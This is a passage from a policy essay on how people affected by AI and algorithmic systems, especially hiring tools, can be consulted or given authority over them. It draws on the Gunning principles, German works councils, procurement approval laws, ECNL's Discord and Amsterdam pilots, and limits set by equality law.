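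In Britain, the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 court case, require a public body to consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough information for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. They apply when a public body has a duty to consult or chooses to, so they do not require a private employer to consult applicants.

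The Supreme Court endorsed the principles in 2014, in a case against the London borough of Haringey. The council had asked residents about a plan to cut help with council tax, implying that the cut was the only possible response to a loss of government funding. It didn't mention alternatives such as raising the tax or using its reserves. The court ruled the consultation unlawful but didn't make Haringey start again, because the scheme was already in its second year. A public employer that offered applicants three fairness metrics and hid the option of dropping the software would risk the same criticism.

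A legal duty to notify the public stopped an algorithm in Arkansas. The state had begun using it to set how many hours of home care disabled people received, and some lost hours they depended on. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change. Officials later brought in a different assessment tool. The ruling gave people time and leverage, but no lasting say over how the state measured their needs.

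| Law or rule | Who must follow it | Duty to consult affected people | Duty to respond | Right to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private firms, from December 2027 | No, only a suggestion | No | No |
| GDPR impact assessment | Organisations planning high-risk uses of personal data | Where appropriate | Guidance says to record reasons | No |
| US memo on federal AI | Federal agencies | Where appropriate | No duty to reply to individuals | No |
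| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The questionnaire asks about it | No | No |
| Gunning principles | British public bodies that consult | Govern how, not whether | Must consider responses properly | No, but a court can overturn the decision |
| German works council law | Employers with a works council | Yes, through the council | Must negotiate | On some matters, until a settlement |

### Consent from a works council

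Employees of a German company can elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and to set guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss. Since 2021 the law has explicitly covered guidelines drawn up with AI. A written fairness criterion for a hiring tool would probably count as such a guideline.

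If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. This prevents the council from blocking a system forever and the employer from imposing a plan on its own. As in the earlier bargaining example, that should push the employer to offer more.

German courts have enforced works councils' powers over workplace software, within limits. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer needed its works council's agreement on a Facebook feature that let the public post comments about individual staff. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The rule on monitoring didn't apply because staff used private accounts and the employer couldn't see what they did. The council's power depended on what the software could reveal to the employer, so a general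 objection to AI wasn't enough.

The greater weakness for hiring is that the council is elected by current employees, who may be competing with outside applicants for the same posts. A council might strongly oppose software that rates the employees it represents, but care much less about how a tool treats people who have never worked there. It could still help applicants, because it can demand information that they never see.

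### Approval before purchase

A deployer is freest to reject a system before it signs a contract. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025) report in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* that American ordinances requiring public oversight of police surveillance purchases have slowed those purchases and brought community leaders into evaluations that used to be hidden. Under these laws, residents usually advise, as in Oakland, and elected councillors decide. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board recommended against putting licence-plate readers on streetlights, but the city council approved them.

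An approval rule can still help protesters by giving them a decision to challenge. California requires elected officials to approve police policies on military equipment. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots to kill in extreme situations. After a public outcry, they reversed the decision a week later, before police had used a robot this way. Detroit's critics of facial recognition had no such vote to challenge in 2017.

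A public agency can also write participation into its contract with a vendor. Saxena and colleagues suggest requiring vendors to hold community workshops or co-design sessions, since most agencies buy AI systems rather than build them. Unless the contract also specifies what happens when participants reject a feature, the vendor can hold the sessions and still deliver the product it had already planned.

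### A seat, the data or an expert

German workers also elect some company directors, who fill a third of the supervisory board seats in many mid-sized firms. On a nine-seat board, the three worker directors can ask difficult questions and see documents early, but the other six can always outvote them.

The economists Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested the effect of these seats using a 1994 reform that ended the requirement to have worker directors for some newly registered firms but kept it for older ones. They compared firms registered just before and just after the change. Worker directors had little or no effect on wages, and the firms that had them invested more. This suggests that giving workers a vote does not deter investment, but also that a minority of seats does not shift much money or power.

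Control over data can give affected people more power than consultation does. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading phrases, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition tool and refused to hand them to outside companies. It could set its terms because such recordings were scarce. Even so, in 2022 OpenAI released a speech model that could process Māori, trained on audio from the internet.

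Job seekers are in a weaker position than Te Hiku. Employers and job portals already hold their CVs, and a hiring tool trained on a million applications will barely change if a thousand people withdraw theirs. Refusing to submit new data may also mean not applying for a job.

Under any of these arrangements, affected people need someone who can read the technical documents. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess AI. The employer pays and can't argue that the council could manage alone, although the two sides must still agree on the person and the fee. In California, a consumer group that makes a substantial contribution to a utility regulator's decision can claim back its costs, including lawyers and experts. This condition discourages groups from claiming for work that contributes little, but it favours those that can afford to wait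 for the money.

### How to make a consultation count

Few organisations will give up a decision voluntarily, so it matters how much a good consultation can achieve. The most detailed guide is ECNL's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), written with the consultancy SocietyInside after input from more than 300 people and groups. Its criteria are a purpose that participants share, a process they can trust and a visible effect on the result.

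It advises organisers to state before the first meeting what they can't change, so that people can decide whether to come. Organisers should also pay participants for their time and travel, and consider an independent facilitator. The staff who will have to act on the findings should join early, because otherwise the findings may reach engineers who have no time or budget for them. Afterwards, the organisation decides which suggestions to accept, records why it rejected the rest, tells participants, and asks for their reaction before the system goes live.

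Those last steps amount to a voluntary duty to respond. They would fix the organiser's complaint that participation is "not traceable". An employer could simply record that job seekers asked it to ignore gaps in employment, that doing so in a test changed 11 of the 100 names on the shortlist, and that it adopted the change. The framework also advises asking whether anyone needs the system before designing it. But the organisation still judges its own compliance, and participants have no remedy if it skips a step.

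ECNL tried the framework with Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, which was developing AI to detect bullying and harassment. ECNL's *From theory to practice* (2025) reports that the consultations ran from June 2024 to February 2025, online and in Amsterdam, Lisbon, San Francisco and Taipei, and included digital rights experts, activists and young people. Outside foundations paid for ECNL's time, and Discord covered direct costs such as travel and compensation for online participants.

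Participants told the company things it needed to know. Discord's *Designing safer player spaces with AI* explains that insults can be friendly banter within a team, while harassment can be subtle enough for software to miss. Teenagers said that their slang changes constantly and that sarcasm can reverse a message's meaning. A model that flags rude words would wrongly flag some banter between friends and miss some bullying.

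Neither organisation names a feature of the models that changed as a result. Discord wrote that it was "actively reviewing" the findings. ECNL believes that starting early let it influence several product areas, but admits that it could only make recommendations. The pilot was near the bottom of the Democracy Levels scale, which Tech Policy Press describes as running from processes that inform a decision to ones that bind it. Discord may have used the advice since then, but to find out, outsiders would need the kind of change log that the framework recommends.

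### What changed on Amsterdam's scan bike

In the second pilot, Amsterdam was developing a bicycle with cameras and software that recognises objects in the street, such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets. The city first surveyed 862 residents in August 2023, and also used the survey to recruit people for later meetings (City of Amsterdam, 2024). Ten residents came to the first meeting in February 2024, and design sessions followed from April to June.

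According to ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025), the city also held a focus group of about 40 people, and its panel of 15 deliberately included critics of AI. The contract for AI suppliers required them to support residents' involvement. After each session, the team shared a summary explaining how it had used people's suggestions or why it hadn't.

| What residents raised | Reported result |
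|---|---|
| The cameras could collect too much | The team compared four options, from storing many images to storing only locations, and changed its rules on keeping data |
| People wouldn't recognise the bike | The city added lights and stickers |
| When and where the bike would scan | The team adjusted the times, places and frequency |
| Whether the city should scan streets at all | Residents discussed less intrusive alternatives, while development continued |

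The changes to data and scanning matter more than the stickers because they limit what the city can learn about people. The debate in the last row shows that residents could raise the question of whether the city should build the system, though ECNL presents it as proof that they could influence that decision. Neither account suggests that the panel could have stopped the project, and the team kept developing the technology during the discussions.

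The city did add a document on residents' hopes and concerns to the papers its leaders receive before deciding. This modest reform takes objections beyond the technical team, which has an obvious interest in continuing, to the city's leaders. Both accounts of the pilot report that trust grew, but they come from organisations that ran it, and neither had a comparison group. The project was also easier than most, because it involved a bicycle used to look for scaffolding and didn't require ranking people, and residents never had to choose between conflicting fairness criteria.

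### Time, money and a thousand employers

Amsterdam set aside €30,000 for participation in the scanning project. That is about 6% of what the city says it spent on Smart Check, the abandoned welfare algorithm, so participation would have been worth the money if it had stopped that project in its first year. The €30,000 probably leaves out much of the staff time. ECNL also reports that participation added months to the usual schedule and that some people felt it slowed development without improving the result.

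Delaying a new tool to hold meetings can also harm people. If the tool would stop qualified applicants from being rejected by mistake, some of them miss out on a job each month it is delayed. If it is worse than the current process, the delay protects applicants. An organisation usually doesn't know which is true when it starts consulting, so it has reason to test the tool on past applications while the panel meets.

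The costs become much harder to justify when one vendor sells the same product to thousands of employers. If 1,000 of them each spent €30,000 on a panel, the total would be €30 million, and the vendor couldn't satisfy all 1,000 sets of requests. A single panel at the vendor would cost €30 per employer, but its members wouldn't know that one employer uses the score to order interviews and another uses it to reject people automatically.

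It would be sensible to divide the decisions between the vendor and the employers. A panel at the vendor could discuss the input features, which groups to include in tests and whether employers can switch features off. Each employer would still decide with its own workers and applicants what the score is for and how large a gap to permit. The AI Act already lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier impact assessment, including one by the provider. Without a rule about which questions remain local, every employer could end up relying on an assessment made without any consultation.

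General-purpose models make the problem worse. Bondre cites Suresh and colleagues, who argue that affected communities can hardly shape a foundation model (a large model that companies adapt for many tasks) because its makers design it to be usable everywhere. Someone applying for a warehouse job has no realistic way to influence how such a model was trained. But an employer that uses it to summarise CVs can still test the summaries and let applicants correct them.

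### Who turns up

Stronger powers also give people more reason to try to capture them. Bondre warns that educated, technically confident people often dominate participatory projects that claim to speak for a wider community. In New York, organisations with lawyers and statisticians shaped the details of Local Law 144, while job seekers were nearly absent. A veto would have given those organisations more power over job seekers. ECNL admits that it relied heavily on its existing partners in the Discord pilot because it had little time to build new networks.

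Organised groups can't just be kept out, however, because a union or a disability charity can follow a system for years, while a randomly chosen applicant may find a job and lose interest within a month. One workable arrangement is for organisations to hold the employer to its promises and for randomly selected, paid applicants to decide between the options. The employer should publish who funded the organisations and which groups had no representative. A majority on the panel could still outvote the people most at risk, so those people would still need rights that no vote can remove.

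### Choices that equality law rules out

The law limits which fairness criteria participants can choose. American law prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, sex, religion or national origin. In the example of the 30 offers, a panel might vote for the 20–10 split, which gives both groups the same selection rate. An employer that set a lower pass mark for group B to reach that split would probably be breaking the law, even if the panel's vote was unanimous.

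British law lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group when two candidates are equally qualified. Cheshire Police tried to use this rule by treating all 127 applicants who had passed its selection process as equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled in favour of a rejected white heterosexual man, because the applicants weren't all equally qualified. A panel that called all 75 qualified applicants equal, in order to choose freely among them, might face the same objection.

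These limits matter less if participants can discuss more than which metric to use. A panel can recommend replacing a degree requirement with a practical test, advertising in different places or removing an input that has little to do with the job. The employer can then apply one standard to everyone. In the example of the 30 offers, the practical test also ended the conflict between two metrics. A consultation limited to metrics may offer participants only choices that are unlawful or make little difference.

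The law can also restrict the data needed to check a criterion. European law specially protects some types of personal data, including ethnicity and health. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Deployers are allowed but not required to do this, so if a panel in France or Germany asks for a check by ethnic group, the employer may be able to do one and still decline.

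### Who should hold the authority?

If participants have no authority they can enforce, the organisation consulting them can withdraw their influence as soon as their advice becomes expensive to follow. Writers on participatory AI often praise the top of Arnstein's ladder, where citizens hold real power. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés share that aim but argue that the field has not examined closely enough the legal, economic and political arrangements that would redistribute power. *The Right to AI* compared nine participatory projects and found that many put sharing knowledge ahead of sharing power.

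An obvious objection to giving affected people this authority is that elected and legal bodies already hold it. A city council answers to every resident, including those who don't attend meetings, while a community board with a veto may answer only to the people who appointed it. Courts can stop an unlawful system, and regulators can investigate one. The record so far partly supports this objection. A minister withdrew England's exam grades, a lawsuit changed how Detroit police use facial recognition, and a court stopped the Arkansas algorithm.

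But that reply holds only if affected people can reach those bodies. Almost every American state bars people in prison from voting, so the people a parole score affects most can't help remove the officials who chose it. Job seekers have no vote at the company that rejected them, and can sue only if they find out that software was involved and gather enough evidence of discrimination. Under the 2026 amendments, European bodies that enforce equality law can demand documents about an AI system through the regulator that supervises it, but this helps only if somebody gives them a reason to investigate.

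A German works council gets its power from a law passed by an elected parliament, and a court decides the limits of that power. Legislators could also give power to people outside the workforce. Kaminski and Malgieri note that Okidegbe has called for communities to hold a veto over algorithms in criminal justice, and themselves propose a group right to contest AI. Affected people could use this right to challenge a system's results together, and their challenge could change the system's design or end its use.

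For hiring, an association of job seekers backed by a regulator seems more promising than giving job seekers a veto over every purchase of a hiring tool. The applicants for one job don't know one another and may never apply to that employer again, so it is hard to say who would vote. An association could collect records of rejections from hundreds of employers that use the same tool and notice a pattern that no single employer's panel would see. A regulator could then require the vendor to test the tool, and suspend its use if the vendor refused. But people would have to lose out on jobs before anyone could prove what was wrong with the tool.
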